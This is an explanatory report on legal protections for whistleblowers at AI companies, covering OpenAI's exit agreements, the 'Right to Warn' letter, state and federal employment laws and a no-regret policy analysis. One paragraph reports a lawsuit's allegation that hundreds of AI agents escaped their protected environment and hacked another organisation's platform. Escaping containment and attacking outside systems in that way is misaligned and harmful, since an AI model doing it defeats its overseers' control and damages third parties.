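# Whistleblower and disclosure protections for AI company workers, and how they fit with existing employment rights

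## What are whistleblower protections, and why did AI employees ask for them?

Whistleblower protections are rules that forbid an employer to punish a worker for reporting wrongdoing or danger through a permitted route. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives a typical definition: legal safeguards against retaliation for people, generally employees, who report misconduct, crime, fraud or other wrongdoing in their organisation. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts more than fifty US federal statutes with such rules. Some only let the worker sue over retaliation, while others also offer a monetary reward for the report. Congress has tended to act after a disaster that nobody inside had spoken up about. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that the collapse of the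 energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act.

Workers at AI companies began campaigning publicly for their own whistleblower protections in 2024. The main argument for listening to them is that the people who helped create a new model will often be the only ones able to identify its risks (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). A government could also learn about those risks by requiring safety tests, audits or incident reports, but the United States mostly did not require these when Bullock and Arnold wrote.

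### How a case unfolds

A whistleblower case starts when a worker learns of a problem, such as a bad safety test result that the company leaves out of its public statements, or a security hole that could let an outsider copy a model. The worker reports it to a manager or the board, to a government body, or to the public, perhaps through a journalist. The employer then retaliates, for example by dismissing, demoting or threatening the worker, or by taking away their shares in the company. The worker then seeks a remedy, such as getting the job back, lost pay or damages.

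Employment in the United States is at-will by default, which means an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason that no law forbids. A whistleblower law forbids dismissing a worker for making certain reports, which lawyers call protected disclosures. The conditions vary from law to law, but whether a report qualifies depends on who makes it, what it is about, who receives it and what the worker believes. A law may cover employees but not contractors, and a worker may lose protection by telling a newspaper something that the law protects only when it is reported to a regulator.

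Whistleblower laws usually require the worker to have reasonably believed the report, meaning they had good grounds for it, even if it later proves mistaken. Insiders seldom have all the facts, so if a law protected only accurate reports, workers would have to risk their jobs on the outcome of an investigation that had not yet begun.

It is harder to decide which disclosures to protect when they concern AI. Most laws protect reports of lawbreaking. A few also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger", a standard that covers serious, concrete risk even where nobody has broken a law. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) raises the concern that workers may struggle to meet this standard, because the nature and timing of the risks from powerful AI are hard to determine in advance and experts disagree about them. It describes a proposal that would instead protect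 anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Sayidali and colleagues are less worried about the existing standard, noting that federal law has used it for decades and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

Even a worker who meets every condition has to show that they were punished because of the report. In January 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to show how hard retaliation is to prove, and an outsider cannot know which account is right.

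*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that between 57 and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and that fear of it weighed against reporting in more than 40% of the cases. I would not infer a general rate from these numbers, because the cases are not a random sample and cannot include people whom fear silenced completely, but they suggest the fear has some basis.

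### Speaking, being heard and being made whole

The right to speak, a channel for speaking and a remedy for punishment are separate, and a worker can have one without the others. The right to speak means that no contract or law prevents the worker from speaking. A channel is a person or office that receives reports and can act on them. A remedy is what the worker can obtain after the employer retaliates. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, asked the US Senate for both a channel and a remedy, requesting "a clear point of contact, and legal protections for whistleblowing employees" (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024).

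Having a channel for reporting concerns does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) describes a Microsoft engineer who in 2024 told both the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that the image generator Copilot Designer was producing violent content alongside images of children. Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes.

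Two kinds of contract commonly limit workers' right to speak. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) bars a worker from sharing confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement bars a worker from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. In a LessWrong discussion opened by simeon_c, one participant reported signing OpenAI's NDAs at least three times (for a month's work, an event and a talk) and found that reasonable, but thought non-disparagement agreements were far more problematic. Another replied that NDAs do more damage than their wording suggests, because people who are unsure what they can legally say end up sharing almost nothing about the organisation. Bullock and Arnold similarly argue that the threat of a lawsuit can keep a genuine whistleblower quiet long before any court rules, even though a court might well refuse to enforce a broad agreement against them.

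### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the exit agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees. Willison (2024) reproduced the central passage on his blog. The agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

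The clause put strong pressure on employees because they had so much equity at stake. Business Insider explained that technology workers often accept a lower salary in exchange for equity, which can make up most of their pay. A California employment lawyer had told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had signed a promise not to voice them. In a post reproduced by Fortune (2024), Jacob Hilton, who had left OpenAI about a year earlier, wrote that he had signed only to keep his vested equity.

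Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo guessed on LessWrong that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth, counting the equity itself. Refusing preserved his ability to criticise the company later, though the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still applied. He wrote that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say and was "a bit scared of media attention".

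Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI, and said he had not known about the provision, which people have disputed ever since. Vox soon published leaked company papers, including a document dated 10 April 2023 with Altman's signature, which Business Insider described as calling his claim into question. Almost a year later, Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, had accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he had known of the practice. Markov, who had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, made the allegation in a brief filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and it is not a court finding.

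OpenAI reversed course on 23 May. It wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. The company promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and said it was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now. It also released former staff from the clauses they had signed, except where the promise not to disparage was mutual. Because of that exception, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) referred to a majority of past employees rather than all of them. By the end of July, OpenAI had told senators that it had voided the provisions for all current and former employees. Warren and Trahan (2024) cited that statement in a letter asking Altman for copies of the documents.

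Press coverage, not a court or regulator, led OpenAI to withdraw the terms. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had allowed it to propose such terms, so any other AI company could still propose them.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Some OpenAI insiders sought stronger enforcement of existing law by filing a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets. On 1 July 2024, their lawyers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The lawyers asked the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage employees or investors from raising concerns with regulators.

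Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four faults in OpenAI's agreements that the complainants' lawyers alleged and the SEC had not confirmed. They said that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Employees also had to give up the payments that Congress had created to encourage whistleblowers. The agreements were themselves confidential, even though, the lawyers argued, they contained securities violations. The lawyers wanted OpenAI fined even where it had already corrected the terms, presumably because companies have little reason to avoid such terms if they can simply apologise afterwards.

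Members of Congress questioned OpenAI about the matter within weeks. Grassley (2024), the Republican senator from Iowa, asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and how often the company had agreed. OpenAI's handbook now let staff report to any government agency, and Warren and Trahan asked which document governed if the handbook and an employment agreement conflicted.

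The complaint shows that AI workers had some rights in 2024, but that those rights were indirect. Securities law exists to protect investors and markets, so an engineer who fears that a model could help someone build a weapon has to connect that fear to a securities violation before the law is of much use.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

A month earlier, on 4 June 2024, thirteen insiders had already argued that this was not good enough in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Hilton and Saunders, and two came from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the letter.

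The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
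3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may also raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last of these went furthest, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until such a process exists, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

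The signatories justified their requests by arguing that the usual whistleblower laws deal with lawbreaking, while no regulation yet covered many of the dangers that worried them. This generalisation is fairly accurate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a survey of several jurisdictions which found that their protections all focus on violations of law, and Sayidali and colleagues say the same of most US state laws, with New York as the exception.

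Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with a hypothetical case. A company finds in a routine evaluation that its new model, with a little coaxing, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, it releases the model anyway, with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get round, and publicly misdescribes the test results. An employee reports this in confidence to the appropriate government agency, and the company fires them. The company may have broken a law, and a prosecutor might find a violation after a disaster. But Bullock and Arnold doubted that the employee would have any recourse under the law as it stood in mid-2025, and an employee who knew that might never make the report.

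CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from a research centre at Northwestern University, criticised the signatories for focusing on regulations and NDAs when they should have been warning people about bias, misinformation and loss of control over AI systems. The letter does mention those dangers only in passing and describes no particular incident, but the signatories' complaint was that confidentiality agreements kept them from being specific. The weakness that Cortese and colleagues identify seems more serious to me. The letter made its requests to companies, and nobody can enforce a voluntary commitment without a law behind it.

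Employees' wish for a way to reach independent experts has been especially contentious. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said talking to METR was his job. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with two other advocates for AI whistleblowers, Balesni was told he had lost the company's trust by speaking too much to outside safety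 organisations. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Twenty House Democrats called them "apparent whistleblowers" and demanded an explanation from OpenAI by 13 November, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

Whatever the facts turn out to be, the researchers probably had no whistleblower protection. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) quotes Bullock, a lawyer who supports AI whistleblower legislation, explaining that existing law generally protects Californians who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not those who report to private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law that covered disclosures to an outside AI safety organisation and thought there probably should not be one, although the signatories of 2024 had wanted such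 a route.

Legislators considering a response face two questions. The first is whether protection for AI workers is worth having under any view of AI risk, including the view that the danger is small. Bullock and Arnold believe it is, "however concerned or unconcerned one may be". The second is whether new rules should replace the rights these workers already hold, add to them, or become part of a stronger law for workers in every industry.

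## What do existing employment rights cover, and where do they stop?

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. A US worker who reports a danger at an AI company must instead rely on a patchwork of state statutes, federal statutes on particular subjects or industries, and court decisions. Congress has passed separate whistleblower statutes for industries such as railways and food production, and some of these protect workers who report hazards that break no rule. Bullock and Arnold cite the protection for railway workers who report "hazardous safety or security conditions". No similar federal statute covers people who test AI models.

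Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical company, which releases a model that can plan devastating cyberattacks, is a useful case for comparing these laws. Its evaluators expect such attacks to cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. An employee reports the weak safeguards and the misdescribed test results in confidence to a government agency. Whether the company may then fire the employee depends largely on facts that have nothing to do with how dangerous the model is, such as which state the employee works in, which agency received the report and whether the company's shares trade on a stock exchange. Assuming that no AI-specific statute applies, the position is roughly this:

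| Source of protection | Who has it | For reporting what | To whom | Remedy | The employee in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of any statute, rule or regulation | Government, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Damages, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 | Doubtful; the false statements offer the best argument |
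| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Violations, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor, or a public body after trying to notify the employer | Reinstatement or front pay, lost wages, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages | Probably protected |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees, including some contractors | Violations, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Government, a supervisor, an officer or a board member | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, legal fees, up to $10,000 in damages plus a $10,000 penalty | Probably protected |
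| Court-made public-policy claim | Employees in most states | Matters of clearly established public policy, often a specific violation | Varies by state | Damages for dismissal | Doubtful |
| National Labor Relations Act | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors or contractors | Working conditions, when employees act together | Colleagues, the employer, government or the public | Reinstatement and back pay through a federal board | Probably not protected |
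| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Employees | Hazards at work | The employer or the federal safety agency | Reinstatement and back pay, if the Labor Department sues | Not protected |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Mainly employees of public companies | Securities, shareholder, bank, mail or wire fraud | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | Possibly, at a public company |
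| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the SEC | Securities violations | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, possible reward | Only if the agency was the SEC |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone with information for the SEC | Possible securities violations | The SEC | SEC action against the company | Stops a contract from blocking a report to the SEC |

### Reports of lawbreaking in California

LawAI treats section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection because most companies that develop the largest models have their headquarters in the state. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, forbids employers to retaliate against employees for disclosing information that they have reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in lawbreaking and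 those whose employer suspects that they have reported or are about to report.

The statute also applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". This helps safety staff, because a company cannot argue that an evaluator who reported a violation was only doing the job and is therefore unprotected.

California widened this law in stages. According to an opinion published by California Courts, it originally covered only disclosures to a government or law enforcement agency. In 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, legislators added protection for workers who refuse to break the law, along with the civil penalty of up to $10,000. The penalty now goes to the employee, but it is negligible for a large AI company and tiny compared with the equity some of these workers hold, so a claim for lost pay and other damages matters far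 more.

Section 1102.5 now also covers reports made inside the company, and a lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may show how well that protects an AI safety worker. Devin Kim says xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about the safety and discriminatory bias of its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Commentary from a law firm, BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, dates the dismissal to September 2025, days before Kim planned to present his findings to the company's leaders. He sued in June 2026. To win under section 1102.5, he will need to connect his warnings to a law he had reasonable cause to think xAI was breaking. Showing that Grok was unsafe would not be enough by itself.

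The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example faces the same difficulty. The employee reported to a government agency, a recipient the statute covers, but Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain that the company broke the law. The employee would do better to focus the report on the misdescribed test results than on the decision to release the model, because lawmakers have long regulated what companies tell customers and investors but have only begun to regulate how they release models.

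In November 2026 four advocacy groups tested how far one of those older laws reaches by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under a California statute on unfair business practices. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by alleging that in July hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their protected environment and hacked another organisation's platform. The groups may lose. But if a court agrees that the companies' handling of their models violated the statute, conduct that had looked merely dangerous will count as a violation of state law, which a Californian employee may report. Even before any ruling, an employee could cite the groups' legal theory as a reason for believing that a law was broken, though a judge might not find that belief reasonable.

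### Dangers that break no law

Suppose the company in the example had said nothing about its tests. The employee would still know about the dangerous model and its weak safeguards, but would have no false statement to report, so section 1102.5 would probably not help. LawAI describes a similar case, where tests show that a model can give a bad actor extremely effective help with making a biological weapon. If the company releases the model without breaking any law, it may fire an employee who warns the government.

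Bullock and Arnold expect cases like this because legislators and courts usually lag behind new technology. They give the example of Napster, a music file-sharing service that launched in 1999, when nobody knew whether it was legal. By the time courts ruled against Napster, new sites were using slightly different technology. Judges found those sites lawful until the Supreme Court reversed their decisions in 2005. A Napster employee who had reported the company in its first months would have had trouble naming the law it was breaking. The legal delay cost copyright holders money, but the harm from a similar delay over a model that can plan attacks on power grids would be harder to repair.

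Some US criminal offences are very broad, so dangers that break no law may be rare. That does little to help employees, who have to decide whether to speak, usually without a lawyer, long before a prosecutor tries to apply one of those offences, and who will face the consequences if they guess wrong.

### Danger reports in New York and Illinois

New York closed much of this gap in 2022. Under the earlier version of Labor Law section 740, a worker had to report a violation of law that also endangered public health or safety, or that amounted to health care fraud. Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York Expands Whistleblower Protections* (2022) notes that the worker also had to prove that the violation had actually occurred. Under amendments in force since 26 January 2022, a report can qualify if it concerns either a violation of law or a danger to public health or safety. According to the law firm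 Epstein Becker Green, an employer can no longer defeat a claim just by proving that it committed no violation.

The current text, New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects a worker who reasonably believes that an activity, policy or practice of the employer breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The employee in the example would have a good case on the second ground, because a test result that shows what the model can do is more specific than a general fear about AI. Tens of millions of dollars in losses might not count as a danger to health or safety, but attacks that crippled hospitals or water supplies surely would, so the employee should describe those consequences in the report.

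New York also requires the worker to make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor, and to give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem, before going to a public body. The worker may skip this step in five situations, including an imminent and serious danger to the public, a reasonable belief that the supervisor would conceal the evidence, and a reasonable belief that the supervisor already knows and will not act. The last exception fits the example well because the company released the model despite having its own evaluators' results. A cautious employee would still write to a supervisor first, because a court might find that the exception did not apply.

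After that step, the employee can report to any federal, state or local agency, any court or police force, or any member of Congress or their staff, all of which New York counts as public bodies. So a worker who is unsure which part of government handles AI does not lose protection by picking the wrong office.

Illinois also protects reports of danger, although Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among state laws, and Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, cite only New York for this kind of protection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Whistleblower Act*, as amended from 1 January 2025, covers a worker who believes in good faith that the employer's conduct "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The worker may report to a government agency without first warning the employer. The amended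 Act also covers reports made inside the company, according to Vedder Price's *Expanded Employee Whistleblower Protections Are in Effect in Illinois*.

Illinois offers stronger enforcement than New York in some respects. The state's Attorney General can investigate and sue on a worker's behalf, and an employer that violates the Act commits a misdemeanour. But New York protects a worker who refuses to take part in a dangerous activity, whereas the corresponding Illinois section covers only refusals to break the law. An Illinois engineer who told the government about the model in the example would probably be protected, but one who refused to help release it might not be.

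Bullock and Arnold doubted that their employee would have any legal recourse. That is fair for California, where most of the relevant workers are, but too pessimistic for New York and Illinois. If two colleagues sent the same report to the same agency, the one in the New York office could have a much stronger claim than the one in San Francisco.

### Dismissal against public policy

Where no statute applies, a fired worker may still have a claim under a rule that judges created. This exception to at-will employment bars employers from dismissing someone for a reason that violates clearly established public policy. The worker sues for damages, as in a personal injury case. Wilson and colleagues count forty-four states with some form of the exception. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Illinois Whistleblower Law* lists the cases that established it in Illinois, starting with *Kelsay v. Motorola* in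 1978.

It is hard to know what counts as public policy. LawAI says that whistleblowing often qualifies when it benefits the public, for example by improving safety. But Wilson and colleagues report that courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statutory violation, which would again leave out warnings about dangers that are legal. Both may be right about different states. LawAI concedes that even a worker with a lawyer often cannot predict the result.

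The employee in the example could usefully add this claim to a lawsuit, but it offers little assurance before they make the report. It also concerns dismissal, so an employer that moves a whistleblower to a worthless project or quietly stops promoting them may never face it.

### Working conditions and safety at work

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees' right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they belong to a union. One example from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, is an engineer at a vegetable packing plant who was fired after reporting safety concerns that affected other employees. A single worker can qualify by speaking for others, though a guide from Worksafe advises that it is safer for two or more workers to act together.

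This protection can reach well beyond the workplace. The Supreme Court held in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978, reproduced by FindLaw) that the Act covered the appeals in a union newsletter, which urged employees to write to their legislators and criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already applied the Act in *Kaiser Engineers v. National Labor Relations Board* (1976) to professional engineers who lobbied legislators over immigration policy because they feared for their jobs. AI workers who jointly campaign against gag clauses, or for a law against retaliation, seem to be doing something similar. Large parts of the "Right to Warn" letter fit this description, because the signatories asked for changes to their contracts and to how companies treat staff who speak out.

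The Act is less likely to protect warnings about the model itself, because a danger to the public is not a working condition. Bricker Graydon's *Be Wary of Concerted Protected Activity* quotes the NLRB's warning that workers can also lose protection by "publicly disparaging your employer's products or services" without relating the complaint to a labour controversy. The employee in the example acted alone and reported a danger to the public, so the Act would probably not apply. It might apply if several evaluators had objected together because managers were pressing them to sign off on false test results.

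The Act excludes supervisors, which it defines to include people who use independent judgement to assign or responsibly direct the work of others. A researcher who leads a safety team could easily meet that definition. More senior staff, who are more likely to know why a company overrode a warning, are therefore less likely to have this protection.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act) is narrower and covers hazards at work. It forbids employers to retaliate against workers who complain about these hazards, and ALI's *Outline of Rights Under US National Labor Relations Act* (2024) adds that the OSH Act and its regulations protect employees who refuse to perform unsafe work. An employee has only thirty days to file a retaliation complaint under the federal Act, and then depends on the Labor Department to take the employer to court.

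The Act can help an AI worker only if the technology could hurt someone on the premises. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, says the company fired him days after he warned executives about its humanoid robots, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). His lawsuit cites tests in which a robot exerted twenty times the force that causes a person pain, DigiconAsia reports. He claims that he was fired for reporting what he saw as breaches of federal safety regulations, under section 1102.5, and for opposing unsafe working conditions, under a second California statute. He also claims that the dismissal violated public policy. A robot that could crush a colleague's hand is a workplace hazard as well as a dangerous product, but the employee in the example could not make the same argument about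 a model that plans cyberattacks, because it threatens people elsewhere.

### Fraud against investors

Securities law offers better prospects if the employee can present the safety problem as a deception. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities violations or shareholder, bank, mail or wire fraud to a supervisor or the government. If the company in the example misdescribed its tests to investors or made false claims to win customers, an employee might reasonably believe it had committed one of these offences.

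Far more AI workers have Sarbanes-Oxley protection than a year ago. Wilson and colleagues observed in June 2025 that many AI companies were privately held. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google's parent company and Meta were already public. OpenAI is now the main exception, having delayed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Until OpenAI lists, its employees generally cannot rely on Sarbanes-Oxley if they report a false safety claim, but Anthropic employees may be able to.

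The Dodd-Frank Act protects workers at both private and public companies from retaliation for reporting securities violations, but only if they have reported to the SEC. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that telling only the employer is not enough. A worker whose original information leads to a successful enforcement action may also receive a reward. The employee in the example might instead report to an agency that deals with cyberattacks, and would then have no claim under Dodd-Frank.

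Both statutes also have a weakness. Wilson and colleagues explain that the complaint about OpenAI to the SEC treated the company's failure to keep its public safety commitments as a way of misleading investors. On that reasoning, they point out, a company that made no safety commitments could develop a highly dangerous model and its employees would have nothing to report. The law would then help workers more at companies that had promised more.

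### Contractors and outside testers

AI companies also rely on people who are not their employees, including freelancers who attack a model to find its weaknesses. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act* quotes California's definition of an employee as "any person employed by an employer", which excludes genuine freelancers. But Section 1102.5 also applies to businesses that obtain workers through a labour contractor, so a tester placed at an AI company by a staffing agency may have a claim against the AI company.

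New York protects individual contractors who are not themselves employers. Illinois treats anyone whom a company permits to work as an employee unless they are free from the company's control, have an independent trade or business, and work either outside the company's usual business or away from its premises. A freelance tester who works in the company's offices would probably count as an employee, while one who works from home might not.

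Staff at an outside evaluation firm are in a weaker position than either. These state laws may protect them from their own employer, but they do not require an AI company to keep hiring the firm after it reports unfavorable findings.

### Reports to the press

If the employee in the example had gone to a newspaper, they would have less protection almost everywhere. The statutes in California, New York and Illinois all specify who may receive a report, and journalists are not among them. Dodd-Frank requires a report to the SEC. Labour law can protect a public statement, but only if it is sufficiently connected to working conditions.

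Some workers nevertheless trust the press more than official channels. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who wrote in an anonymous survey that, for urgent and significant concerns, anonymous disclosure to journalists "might be the most effective approach", but who would have preferred a more direct and structured channel if one had existed. One reply cannot show how common this view is, but it suggests that a worker may choose the route with the least legal protection because the protected ones seem useless.

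### Contracts that deter people who may lawfully speak

A worker can hold every right in the table and still stay silent because of a contract. Another employee in the same survey believed that using government channels would have broken confidentiality agreements with the company. In California that belief would often be mistaken. Section 1102.5 forbids employers from making or enforcing any rule or policy that prevents employees from reporting suspected violations of law to the government. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Federal law also gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation.

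Few workers know these rules in detail, and companies have little reason to explain them. LawAI notes that some companies adopt very broad agreements out of caution, not to silence anyone, but that the effect on a potential whistleblower is much the same. To help inform workers, New York requires employers to post a notice of their rights under section 740 where employees will see it.

All of these limits on contracts apply only to reports of lawbreaking. Even Illinois, which protects a worker who warns the government of a lawful danger, bans only company policies that prevent reports of violations. California allows employers to act against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a company might claim that its unpublished test results are trade secrets. An engineer in San Francisco who wants to warn the government about a dangerous but lawful release therefore risks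 being fired, which section 1102.5 does not forbid in this case, and being sued for breach of contract, even if a court would eventually refuse to enforce the agreement.

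## Why are these protections called a no-regret measure?

Existing law leaves an engineer in San Francisco exposed to retaliation if they report a dangerous but lawful release. To close that gap, legislators who disagree about how dangerous AI is would have to agree on a new law. Supporters say legislators need not settle that disagreement first, because a ban on retaliation would be worth having whether the danger turns out to be great or small. That would make the ban a no-regret measure, a policy whose benefits exceed its costs in every scenario that people think plausible. This is a demanding standard, and a policy does not meet it just by having low costs.

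### Measures worth doing anyway

The idea comes from climate policy, where governments had to decide how far to cut emissions before anyone knew how much damage warming would do. In 1995, the *Summary for Policymakers* from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, gave a strict definition. The benefits of a "no regrets" measure must equal or exceed its cost to society, even without counting the benefit of limiting climate change. Such measures were also called "measures worth doing anyway". Insulating a factory can qualify, because the owner saves on fuel whatever happens to the climate. For AI, the equivalent test would be whether the law's benefits equal or exceed its cost to society without counting any catastrophe that a whistleblower might help avert.

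A low-regret measure has to meet a weaker test than a no-regret one. UKCIP's *Identifying Adaptation Options* (2007), a British guide to preparing for climate change, describes low-regret options as relatively cheap, with benefits that may be large, mainly if the climate changes as projected. Extra drainage in a new housing development is an example. If rainfall never increases, the developer has wasted a little money. Repairing leaky water pipes is a no-regret option because it is worthwhile in any climate. People who argue that AI whistleblower laws are cheap and might be very valuable have shown only that these laws are low-regret.

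No-regret claims also face a standard objection, that a measure with such clear benefits would already have been adopted. The IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, part of a later assessment, explains that such measures exist only where markets or institutions are failing. With whistleblowing, the failure is that a company can gain from retaliation even when society as a whole loses. Silencing an employee may spare the company embarrassment or a delayed launch, while people outside it bear much of the danger.

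### Calculating regret

Decision theorists define an action's regret as the gap between its result and the best result any available action would have achieved in the same circumstances. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) describes minimax regret, a rule Savage introduced in 1951 for people who cannot assign probabilities to the possibilities they face. They find the largest regret each action could cause, then choose the action for which it is smallest. That action can be quite different from a no-regret measure.

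The table below compares three policies: no new law, a ban on retaliation, and a licensing regime that lets companies develop only systems already proven safe. The numbers are illustrative. Each cell gives the policy's net benefit compared with no law, in arbitrary units, followed by its regret in brackets.

| Policy | AI risk is small | AI risk is moderate | AI risk is severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
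| No law | 0 (1) | 0 (5) | 0 (100) | 100 |
| Retaliation ban | 1 (0) | 5 (0) | 20 (80) | 80 |
| Licensing | −30 (31) | −5 (10) | 100 (0) | 31 |

If the risk is small, the ban gives the best result, a gain of 1. Licensing loses 30 because it delays useful products to prevent harms that would not have happened, so its regret is 1 − (−30) = 31. If the risk is severe, licensing averts a disaster and gains 100. The ban gains only 20, so its regret is 100 − 20 = 80.

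The ban is a no-regret measure here because its net benefit is positive in all three scenarios, so it always beats doing nothing. Another policy could still be better. The minimax regret rule selects licensing, because its largest regret, 31, is the smallest figure in the last column. If licensing lost 90 in the small-risk scenario instead of 30, its largest regret would be 91 and the rule would select the ban.

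The label also depends on the smallest benefit in the table. If the ban lost 1 unit in the small-risk scenario instead of gaining 1, it would be a low-regret measure. The difference would matter little to people who are sure that AI is dangerous, but a sceptic, whom the no-regret argument is meant to persuade, would have no reason left to support the ban.

### Why a ban might pay off in every scenario

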